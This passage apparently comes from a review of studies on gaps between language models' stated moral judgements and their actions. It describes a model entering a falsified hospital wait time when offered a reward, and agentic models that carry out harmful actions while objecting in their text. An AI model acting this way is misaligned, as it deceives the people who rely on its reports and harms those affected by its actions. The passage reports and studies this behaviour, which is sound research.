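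*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to the car-advertisement test. Claude and GPT each wrote half of its 248 scenarios, and every scenario has a twin that removes the temptation. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency room wait is thirty-eight minutes. If she reports less than thirty, the hospital gets a bonus that will save three jobs, including hers. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 trials. Without the bonus and the threat to the jobs, it no longer did this in most trials.

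This looks like an outweighed value. If the model gave accuracy no weight, we would expect it to have no preference between the true and false figures once the reward for lying was removed. But it might still prefer the true one for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to copy numbers from the prompt, so the case isn't conclusive.

He selected these scenarios because the model's behaviour in them was mixed or clearly went against its judgement. In 19% of them, the model usually took an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the twins. The difference is uncertain, with a lower limit of about zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the scores the model gives each option before answering, shows a small effect of temptation.

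Temptation can't explain the 10%. The model reasoned before giving its judgement but had to act by printing a single letter at once, so part of the gap may be a failure of execution. Reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the model's choices towards its judgement, with or without temptation, which supports this explanation. But it also moved the choices towards following a written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't there. Perhaps the rules had more weight in the model's choices than the people they are supposed to protect.

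Training after the initial stage made a large difference. Reblitz-Richardson found the gap in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not in Tulu 3, which starts from the same base model. These are all small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

A gap can also appear because researchers force a model to state a preference it doesn't have. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, once from the model's abstract comparisons of pairs of values and once from its choices in moral dilemmas. When they let the models answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons and excluded those answers, the correlation between the two rankings rose for many models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, many models rarely chose either option, and the correlation fell to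 around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought its choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. So even when a model's instructions include its stated values, those values may not have any more influence on its choices.

The most likely failures of execution come from models that can act through other software, for example by sending an email or changing a file. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model had made a substantive request to such software. In 8.57% of them, the model carried out a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text. The rate varied widely, and was about half for Llama-4-Scout, across 272 cases. The objection may have had some weight but failed to stop the action, as when the faulty car program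 posts A although B has the higher total. Or the model may have learned to print objections unconnected to what it does. To tell these apart, researchers would have to make the harmful action less useful for the task and see whether the model stopped.
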